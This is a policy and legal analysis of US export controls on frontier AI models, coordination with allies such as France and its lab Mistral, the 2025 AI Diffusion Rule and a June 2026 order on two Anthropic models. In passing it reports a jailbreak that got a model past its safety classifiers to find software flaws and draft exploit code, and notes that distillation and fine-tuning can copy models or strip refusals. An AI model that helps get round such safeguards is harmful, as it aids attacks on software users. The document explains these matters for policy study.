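# Coordinating US restrictions on frontier AI models with allied countries, and the case of France's Mistral

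## How a country restricts the export of an AI model, and why other countries matter

An export control bars people from sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Most export controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, advanced chips and encryption software. Since January 2025 the United States has twice put export controls on AI models themselves. Both times it targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because their skills, such as finding flaws in other people's software, might help a hostile army or spy service.

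An export restriction works only if the buyer cannot get a close substitute from someone else. Congress recognized this in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which states as policy that controls work best when countries share them, and that one country's control on something widely available elsewhere is generally less effective. Congress also directed the President to seek other governments' cooperation.

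Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is one such supplier and the best-known developer of large AI models in a country allied with the United States. It sells access to some of its models and publishes others for anyone to download, so if France did not match a US restriction, customers that American firms had to turn away could go to Mistral instead.

### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rulebook for dual-use items. The key definitions are in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Nearly everything of US origin is "subject to the EAR", wherever in the world it is, but whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS normally sets these conditions in a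 public rule, but it can also notify one company in writing that it needs a licence for named exports. Lawyers call this an is-informed letter.

If a lab in California sends a controlled file to a company in Paris, that is an export. If the Paris company sends the file on to Dubai, that is a reexport, which may need a US licence even though both places are outside the United States. If the file goes to a new user within France, BIS calls this an in-country transfer, which may need a licence too.

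A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A lab can therefore need a licence to share its own controlled technology with a foreign engineer it employs in the United States. US permanent residents are exempt, as the bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains.

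The foreign direct product rule has the broadest reach. Under it, the US government claims jurisdiction over products made abroad by foreign companies if they used specified US technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The January 2025 rule on model weights took the same approach. It would have covered the weights of a large enough closed model made in a data centre abroad on chips subject to US export controls, wherever the weights were sent. The Trump administration decided not to enforce that rule, but the clause was still in the printed regulations in August 2026 and, as written, could cover a French model.

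The United States may need other governments' help to enforce its export rules abroad. BIS tells its officials to respect the host country's laws as far as possible when they work abroad, and complying with US rules doesn't exempt a company from French ones. If a French company refuses to hand over its records, BIS needs French officials to get them.

Unclassified technology and software are not subject to the EAR once they are published (with exceptions for some encryption and firearms files). Published means that anyone can obtain them and pass them on without restriction, so a model that its developer posts online on those terms counts as published.

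### Weights, access and know-how

Export controls on a machine tool have an obvious target, but controls on an AI model have three possible targets, which behave quite differently.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Controls on weights fit export law most easily, because a file crosses a border much as any software does. They also leave the least room for error, because one leaked copy is enough to defeat them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its Llama model only to vetted applicants, but a copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) judged in *Self-Destructing Models* that such leaks in effect cancel the vetting. For a closed-weight model, whose weights stay with the developer and its hosts, a control on weights mostly determines which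 foreign data centres may hold the file.

Most people use a model by remote access, without receiving its weights. They type a question into an app, or their software sends it through a programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back an answer. BIS said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. According to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models broke with that position by treating API access as a release of controlled technology.

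Whether BIS has that power is open to dispute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly grant it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown takes the pending bill as a sign that Congress thinks BIS lacks the power today. That inference seems fair but not conclusive, because the bill's supporters mostly describe the problem as Chinese companies renting American chips through the cloud, rather than renting models, as in IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

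The developer can cut off remote access in minutes, which is a great advantage for the controlling state, but it is difficult to know which users to cut off. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Know-how is everything a lab would need to build the model again, including the training methods, how to prepare the data, and what failed. BIS can control such information as "technology", and the deemed-export rule exists largely to control it. But research results that the researchers intend to publish are not subject to the EAR unless a company decides to keep them secret. So the government can control an internal training recipe but not a conference paper. What an engineer remembers falls somewhere between the two, and nobody has a good way to inspect it.

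### Four leaks, and what a partner would have to do about each

Even if the United States controlled all three perfectly within its own borders, a restricted user could still turn to a foreign lab with a comparable model. Export lawyers call this foreign availability. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the item must come from a non-US source, be of comparable quality, be obtainable in fact, and exist in large enough quantity to make the US control ineffective. If the Commerce Secretary finds all of this, the national-security control is lifted unless the President overrides the finding. A President who does so must then actively negotiate with the governments of the countries where the rival product comes from.

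The procedure is outdated. It rests on a statute that Congress has largely repealed, and its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The four criteria are still the right ones, but quantity applies differently to AI, because a lab can copy a model at almost no cost and only the supply of chips limits how many people it can serve.

To close this leak, the partner government has to restrict its own company. It needs a law that covers both model weights and remote use, since most customers only rent access to models. One partner is not enough if there are several capable labs. Henderson and colleagues write that every developer able to train a comparable model has to agree on how to release it, because a single open model gives everybody an alternative.

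Companies in a partner country can also reexport a US model. A cloud company might host the model lawfully and then sell access to a customer whom the US developer would have refused, or a subsidiary might forward the model's weights. On paper, US law already covers reexport of the weights, but whether it covers resold access depends on the same dispute over BIS's powers. Enforcement falls to the partner, which would have to require its own licence for sending US models onward, make resellers identify their customers, and give investigators access to the records. This is a modest request compared with restraining a national champion, because the company losing the sale is a middleman.

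A partner country would also have to guard against models being taken without permission. Weights in a foreign data centre are only as safe as the building and its staff, so the partner would need security standards for any site that holds them, along with inspections and a duty to report break-ins. A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without a break-in by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it needs only accounts and a great many questions. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported that members of both parties in Congress want the US standards agency NIST to draw up guidance against such campaigns, with China chiefly in mind. That guidance would not bind a reseller in Frankfurt or Singapore, so the partner would have to make its own firms check identities, watch for bulk questioning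 and share what they find. Leaks like these are one reason why Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) assumes that "any single point of control will be circumvented" and recommends several layers of control, including limits on training compute and on access to running models.

Finally, researchers and companies can move. The U.S. Code lets the President control what Americans do abroad only in listed fields: nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, some related facilities, and work for foreign military, security or intelligence services. Building a commercial language model in Paris is not on the list. According to Stanford University AI Index figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The figures count arrivals,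 not departures, but researchers who never come to the United States can work for labs elsewhere without the deemed-export rule applying to them.

A willing partner could write its own deemed-export rule, control technical assistance to restricted countries, and screen foreign purchases of its AI companies. It is much less likely to turn the researchers away, because most governments are trying to attract them. Allied interests probably differ more on this leak than on the other three.

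Governments have tended to coordinate export controls through standing bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on a common control list by consensus. Because consensus is slow, some policymakers and experts favour agreements among smaller groups of like-minded states, known as plurilateral controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*. Under the section of ECRA that Commerce cited in June 2026, the State Department must propose a newly controlled technology to the relevant international bodies. If they have not listed it after three years, the US agency may reconsider whether to keep the US control in place alone.

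### An invented example

Suppose a user in a restricted country would get a value of 100 from the best American model, 80 from an allied lab's best model, and 65 from the best open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The user will choose the best model still available, so a control denies the user only the difference between 100 and that model's value.

| Who restricts its models | Best model left to the user | Value | Denied |
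|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | American | 100 | 0 |
| The ally only | American | 100 | 0 |
| The United States only | Allied | 80 | 20 |
| Both | Downloadable | 65 | 35 |

The ally's cooperation adds 15 here, the gap between its own best model and the best downloadable one, regardless of how good the American model is. If the downloadable model improves to 78, the ally's control adds only 2. Once it reaches 80, the ally's control adds nothing, and the ally would be asking its own lab to give up sales for no gain in security. No alliance, however large, can deny more than 35 while the downloadable model exists, because nobody can recall the file from machines that already have it. If the allied lab had published that file itself, its government could stop only the lab's next release.

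A smooth scale of value is a simplification, since many tasks need a minimum level of skill. If an attack on a computer network needs a model worth 90, the American control alone is enough to stop it. If it needs only 70, the joint control is required, and if it needs only 60, neither control stops it. So two people can agree on all the figures in the table and still disagree about whether the ally matters, if they have different dangers in mind.

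The table also shows only one point in time. If the allied lab needs nine months to reach 100, the American control has created a nine-month delay, which may be enough to repair vulnerable software but far too little for anything else. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the legal site Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They may well be right, but a delay could still be worthwhile. However, controls can also shorten that delay by prompting other countries to build their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

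Cost can change the result in either direction. A downloaded model is free, but running it takes computers that cost money, and a user with few chips may get much less than 65 from it. A user who cares mostly about price may have preferred the downloaded model all along.

Safeguards are a harder problem for the case for controls. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests, notice a suspicious customer and close the account. Henderson and colleagues point out that someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, and nobody monitors how they then use the model. Moving from a model at 100 to one at 65 leaves an honest user worse off, but someone planning an attack may find the model at 65 more useful if it has no safeguards, and the authorities also lose track of him.

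The table also counts only the restricted user. A control that applies to allies and adversaries alike takes the same 20 from a hospital in Lyon, and can make friendly customers wary of US suppliers afterwards. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote after the June 2026 order that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and pointed to Chinese open-weight models as one alternative. Some of that business might go to the allied lab instead. The lab would then have more money to close the gap between 80 and 100, and its government would have more to lose by restraining it.

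## The January 2025 rule on model weights and its list of favoured allies

In its final week in office, the Biden administration published the first US export control on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. Much of the rule concerns advanced AI chips, which exporters would need a licence to send anywhere in the world. It added a similar worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the largest closed-weight models, with easier terms for companies from eighteen favoured allies, including France.

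The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and BIS dropped enforcement two days before that date, so nobody knows how the system would have worked in practice. The text is still useful because it sets out which allies could receive a frontier model's weights, on what terms, and how far US law would reach an ally's own models.

### What BIS controlled

BIS created the export-control code 4E091 for the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. The count includes the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection and selection.

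BIS showed how to calculate the number of training operations for a simple network. Each weight requires about six operations per piece of training data, two when the data passes forward through the network and four when the training algorithm works backwards to correct the weights. Training a model with N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or word fragments.

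Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make dangerous work much easier. Models trained with less were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought controlling them would be ineffective.

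A technical note also covers distillation, though not by name. If more than a tenth of a model's training uses unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer must also count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model is closed, the developer must count the operations used to train it too. Suppose a lab uses 10^25 operations to train a small model, mostly on answers from a closed model that took 2×10^26 to train. The small model's own training is a tenth of the threshold, but the note brings its count above 2×10^26, so its weights need a licence. That is a sensible way to treat a partial copy, but I doubt BIS could have checked compliance abroad, where only the lab knows what it trained on.

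The control did not cover remote access. BIS wrote that it was putting no new restrictions on apps and APIs, and presented this as a strength because customers everywhere could keep using the best models while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

### Open models and the moving threshold

Published weights are outside 4E091 altogether. So is a model that someone builds on top of a published one, unless the extra training is large. The control entry sets that limit at 2.5×10^25 operations, or a quarter of what it would take to match the best open model, whichever is higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2×10^25, but the entry is what binds exporters.)

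BIS gave several reasons for exempting open models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being, since small companies and independent safety researchers depend on models they can download, but it promised to keep watching.

Closed models got a related exclusion. In the rule's introduction, BIS described it as covering any closed model "less powerful" than the best open one. That would make sense, because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The control entry, however, sets the test by training compute. It excludes a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matches the best open one on widely used benchmarks.

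Suppose that figure is 3×10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2×10^26 could then be exported without a licence even if it outperformed the open model, while one trained with 4×10^26 would still need a licence even if it performed worse. BIS added that the figure should not fall as training methods improve, so the effective threshold could only go up.

Any lab could also raise the threshold. The exclusion depended on the best model anyone had published, wherever its developer was, so a strong open release from Hangzhou or Paris would have loosened the US control on American companies' closed models. BIS had no means of stopping foreign labs from publishing such models.

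### Three groups of countries

Twelve of the eighteen favoured allies are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other six are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The list also includes the United States. A summary in the National Law Review leaves out France, but the list in the Federal Register includes it. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, are the least favoured, and all other countries fall between the two groups.

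| Group | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Generally no licence, once the buyer certifies how it will use them | No licence if the storage is secure |
| Middle | Small orders free, larger ones up to a national cap | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Embargoed | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |

Each country in the middle group could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, or up to double that if its government gave Washington assurances about security. A company that passed a security review could have far more, rising to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS scheduled the increases in this limit to keep it about a year behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

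Companies from the middle group were in much the same position on model weights as companies from China. Even a middle-group data centre that had passed BIS's review could not store the weights, because the programme's conditions allowed storage outside the favoured countries only at sites that companies from those countries owned or operated.

The list divided the European Union, including only ten of its 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Austria and the Baltic states went into the middle group, although most of them are NATO allies.

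### What the allies had to do

A company could receive controlled weights under a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. The company or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one of the listed countries. Its data centre could be anywhere outside the embargoed group, so a German company could keep the weights in Warsaw. Poland was not on the list, so a Polish company could not use the exception, even to keep the weights in Paris.

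The site also had to meet three sets of security conditions, which BIS had written for its data-centre programme:

- **The building.** The site had to meet the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, with a yearly check by an assessor that the US programme accredits. BIS also required a windowless server area, and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
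- **The file.** The weights had to be on dedicated machines that no other organisation used. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed API. For a one-terabyte file, that is a rate of about 63 kilobytes a second.
- **The staff.** Anyone with unescorted access needed vetting. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

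The regulation does not limit these conditions to riskier places, although BIS could give that impression when it refers in its introduction to "destinations that pose heightened risks of diversion". Weights qualify for the exception only through the paragraph that contains the storage conditions, so a data centre in Munich would have needed the same guards and the same American-accredited assessor as one in Warsaw. Operators had until January 2026 to comply.

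BIS said it chose countries that already had measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not ask their governments to control the weights of their own labs' models. Instead, it required promises from companies. A French buyer of American chips, for example, had to certify that it would not resell them outside the favoured group without permission, or rent them to an outside company for training a model above the threshold.

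Although BIS sorted countries by how much it trusted them, the rule did little to coordinate controls with allies. BIS instead extended US law directly to allied labs to cover frontier models they might build.

### A French lab and three customers

BIS did this with a new foreign direct product rule, which in effect treats a data centre as a factory and weights as its product. Weights made abroad fall under US law if the model is covered by 4E091 and the "plant" that produced it, or a major component of that plant, is subject to the EAR and on a list of advanced chips and computing equipment. BIS wrote that chips and servers count as major components.

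A factory in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips, but BIS already claims jurisdiction over them under an older foreign direct product rule because the manufacturing process relies on US technology. US jurisdiction therefore extends from American design software to a Taiwanese chip, and from that chip to model weights in France. A lab can't avoid the rule by finishing a model on other hardware, since the rule still covers foreign weights after fine-tuning or compression. The law firm Gibson Dunn concluded in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* that the provision could reach frontier models globally. The text supports that reading, as it contains no exception for developers in allied countries.

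Suppose a lab in Paris trains a closed model with 2×10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in a French data centre, and three customers ask for a copy of the weights. Suppose also that no open model comes close to this one and that BIS is enforcing the rule. The lab can keep the weights on its own servers in France without a US licence, because they neither cross a border nor go to a new user.

| Customer | Closed weights | Open release |
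|---|---|---|
| A German company in Germany | US law applies, but no licence if the storage is secure | No US control |
| A Polish company in Poland | US licence, presumption of denial | No US control |
| A Chinese company in China | US licence, presumption of denial | No US control |

The sale to the German site is lawful under the exception if the site meets the security conditions. If it doesn't, the lab can apply for a licence, and BIS said it would presume approval for favoured destinations. The exception also depends on ownership, and BIS's introduction rules it out for a German subsidiary of a Polish or Chinese group.

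A French company selling a French model to a customer in Poland, another EU country, would have to ask Washington for permission first, and should expect to be refused. The lab could still serve the customer by API from Paris, which the rule did not restrict, or store the weights in its own secure data centre in Poland. That would probably be good enough for most buyers, but it would not help a bank or a defence ministry that refuses to send its data to someone else's servers.

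**China.** The Chinese customer gets the same answer as the Polish one, but the exception covers French-owned sites in Poland and not those in China. The rule did not stop the lab from selling remote access to the Chinese customer, though other US or French rules might.

The lab does not need a licence to post the weights for anyone to download. Once they are published, 4E091 no longer covers them, and the German company, the Polish hospital and the Chinese company can all take a copy. Before publication, the lab would still need a licence to sell the weights privately to the hospital or send a copy to China.

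A headquarters in a favoured country exempted a lab as a recipient of weights but not as a developer, because the exception depended on who received the file and where they kept it. BIS did let companies from favoured countries share controlled weights with their own permanent foreign staff without a deemed-export licence. Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, so it would have been in the same position as the Paris lab with any closed model above the threshold.

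It is less certain that BIS could have made a French lab comply, since French officials might not have wanted to help block a sale to Poland. The obvious way to apply pressure was to restrict the supply of chips. For companies in its data-centre programme, BIS listed the loss of chip allocations and export licences among the possible penalties.

### Why BIS drew the line there, and who objected

BIS believed that every export of weights carries some risk of theft, even to a close ally with good export controls, and that one stolen copy would be enough to defeat the rule's purpose. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, so it wanted a worldwide licence requirement rather than a list of banned destinations.

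But BIS also thought that much of the benefit of AI would come from foreign companies finding uses that American ones would miss, and that US developers might need to store models abroad to serve customers well. The tiers were a compromise between these aims. Releasing models in stages would also give the government time to study each generation before its weights spread widely.

These are good reasons for having tiers, but they don't explain why Spain was in the top tier and Poland wasn't, and BIS published no country-by-country findings. All EU members apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, but each enforces it separately, and BIS may have doubted enforcement in some countries. If so, it is odd that a German company could hold the weights in Warsaw while a Polish company with identical security could not.

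The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the administration announced the rule. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern in a joint statement about limits on chip exports to some EU member states, and said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The control on model weights raised a similar problem for the single market, since the US rule would have required a Paris lab to treat customers in Berlin and Warsaw differently.

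Companies also disliked the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists Nvidia among those that opposed it from the start. Nvidia argued that the rule would do nothing for US security and would cover technology already found in gaming computers. The point about gaming computers seems weak, because BIS kept an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and that exception applied almost everywhere outside the embargoed group.

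The limits on where companies could build were a more serious burden. An American cloud company that wanted BIS's general approval to build data centres abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one country outside the favoured group. BIS expected the whole rule to produce only about 800 extra filings. That estimate may be accurate, but it leaves out the planned data centres that companies would have relocated or cancelled because of the rule.

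### Rescinded in name, still on the books

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

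The complaint about second-tier status is a fair criticism of the country list but a weak argument against controlling weights, because BIS could have controlled them with a longer list of favoured countries or a test based on security alone. The announcement included no separate reason for dropping the weights control, and the new guidance issued with it covered only chips.

The formal rescission was slow. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The agenda entry for that rule described rescinding only "portions" of the framework, so it isn't clear that BIS meant to delete the control on weights.

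*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued in May 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement. GAO found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had only announced a plan to rescind it. Commerce argued that the order not to enforce the rule was a matter of internal discretion, but GAO held that a blanket policy of this kind is itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Congress may vote such rules down.

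The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, because it is still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. Pillsbury also noted that companies had arguably relied on BIS's May 2025 announcement, and the government seems unlikely to prosecute anyone for doing so.

A French lab would also have difficulty finding out whether the rule covers its model. The effective threshold rises with the best open model, and to work it out the lab would need an official estimate or a ruling from BIS, which has told its staff to ignore the rule.

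The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 without relying on 4E091. Mayer Brown reports that the department instead cited its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a provision about foreign military intelligence. The restrictions also covered remote access, which BIS had deliberately left open in 2025, and included no list of favoured countries.

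## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, which made no exception for allies

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In January 2025 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had sorted countries into three groups, but the new order treated all foreign countries alike, so a bank in Paris was in the same legal position as an army unit in Beijing. The order lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer, American or foreign, could use either model.

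### Eighteen days in June

In April Anthropic had announced an earlier Mythos model, which was so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to sell it to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic instead let a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it in a programme called Project Glasswing.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test them for cyber and other security risks. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the US government gets access before any other "trusted partner". Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental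 licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", in a passage that the Center for American Progress quotes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic added classifiers to it, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that seem to seek help with an attack. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

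At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, gave no reasons and set no end date. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

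Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The definition covered many of Anthropic's own staff. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who built and maintain the models are foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

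Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. The letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. An annex named more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic, but Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5.

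Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced the lifting, it had restored Mythos 5 only to the approved US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other organisations in Glasswing, both domestic and foreign.

| User | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US organisation, Mythos 5 | Cut off | Restored | Restored |
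| Its French employee, Mythos 5 | Cut off | Restored | Restored |
| Foreign Glasswing partner, Mythos 5 | Cut off | Cut off | No licence needed, still waiting |
| Any member of the public, Fable 5 | Cut off | Cut off | Back the next day |

A French engineer could thus use Mythos 5 to defend an American bank several days before a French bank could use it at all.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company made four commitments to the government:

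- Officials get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells them quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and shows them its threat reports before publication.
- It sets aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

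According to the summary in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, Lutnick's account of the terms also includes a promise by Anthropic to work with the US government on protocols for future releases. None of Anthropic's four commitments gives an allied government a role in the process.

### Why Commerce acted

The government has published no official explanation, and four accounts of its motive have circulated.

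The bypass has the best sourcing because both sides have given an account of it. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon, which invests in the company and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government imposed the export control as a last resort.

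Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how bad the bypass was. Sacks compared its result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same night, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that turned up minor, already known flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

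Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Amazon and the government both had the original report and could check it, and Commerce lifted the order once a classifier blocked the technique. That suggests Commerce needed the bypass fixed, though it may also have had other concerns.

According to another account, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and officials feared it would copy the model by distillation. On the available evidence, this is little more than a rumour. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that it comes from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody in government ever raised it.

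Semafor reported that US officials were worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Froman repeats a version in which Anthropic shared the model without White House permission, but he attributes it only to "some". This story is better sourced than the one about the China-linked group, since Semafor says it broke the story, but no named official or public document supports it. The two stories could be versions of the same concern, although nothing published establishes that.

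The South Korean story matters most for allied coordination. A 2025 BIS rule put South Korea among eighteen favoured allies and would have allowed a qualifying South Korean company to hold a frontier model's weights. If the story is true, Commerce was worried about one company in a friendly country and responded by cutting off all friendly countries. It could have sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about that company alone, which is how it has usually used such letters for chips.

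The last explanation is political. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company tried to restrict military use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. This evidence is circumstantial, and the administration asked OpenAI to limit its own new model two weeks later, which counts against the political explanation. However, this was only a request, while the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties.

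### How access became an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. His argument needs four steps, and the last is the hardest to defend.

First, a model has to be something the EAR covers. The EAR defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Rozenshtein says weights fit this definition best because they are the model itself in copyable form. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick went further and controlled the models themselves, without naming any item they were needed for.

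Second, Commerce needs the power to control that technology. Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress attached a process to that section. In a letter on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice before it identified the models as emerging technology, and if not, on what basis it had skipped those steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

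Third, it needs a way to bind one company at once. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive skills give that finding a factual basis, but the firm found no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* likewise contrasts the order with earlier letters on chips, which required licences for specific Chinese customers.

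Finally, giving someone access to the model has to count as exporting it. A user in Paris who types a question receives the answer, not the weights or the source code. For a foreigner inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 also count against the order, and all three were still on its website in June 2026.

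Commerce could argue that access to a model gradually transfers some of its technology, because a rival can copy much of the model's ability by asking it enough questions, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay replies that BIS expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. That seems a good reply. Distillation also takes questions in bulk, so it is a reason to control bulk users but hardly a reason to stop individuals from using a model for ordinary tasks such as debugging a spreadsheet.

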